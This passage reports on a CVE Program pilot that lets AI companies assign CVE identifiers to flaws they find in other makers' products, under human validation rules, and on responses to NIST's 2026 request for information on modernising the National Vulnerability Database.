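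The CVE Program has also designed the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which would let AI companies assign CVE identifiers to flaws they find in other makers' products. A company must have people validate each finding, supply reproducible evidence and a complete weakness type, and check the severity where practical. The finder would therefore do some of the work that NVD's staff no longer do for every record. The company may not assign an identifier if the product's maker is itself a CNA, and it must give other makers 72 hours to arrange their own. The pilot doesn't make flaws in models eligible for CVE identifiers.

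In August 2026, NIST published a request for information on how to modernise NVD. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek replied in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, and the Software Safety Institute. They propose four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE system, of which NVD is one part. Chris Gibson, who heads FIRST, told Infosecurity Magazine in the spring that he wanted the US and European databases to work as one federated system. He warned that if they stayed separate, defenders would have to follow several sets of identifiers for the same flaws.
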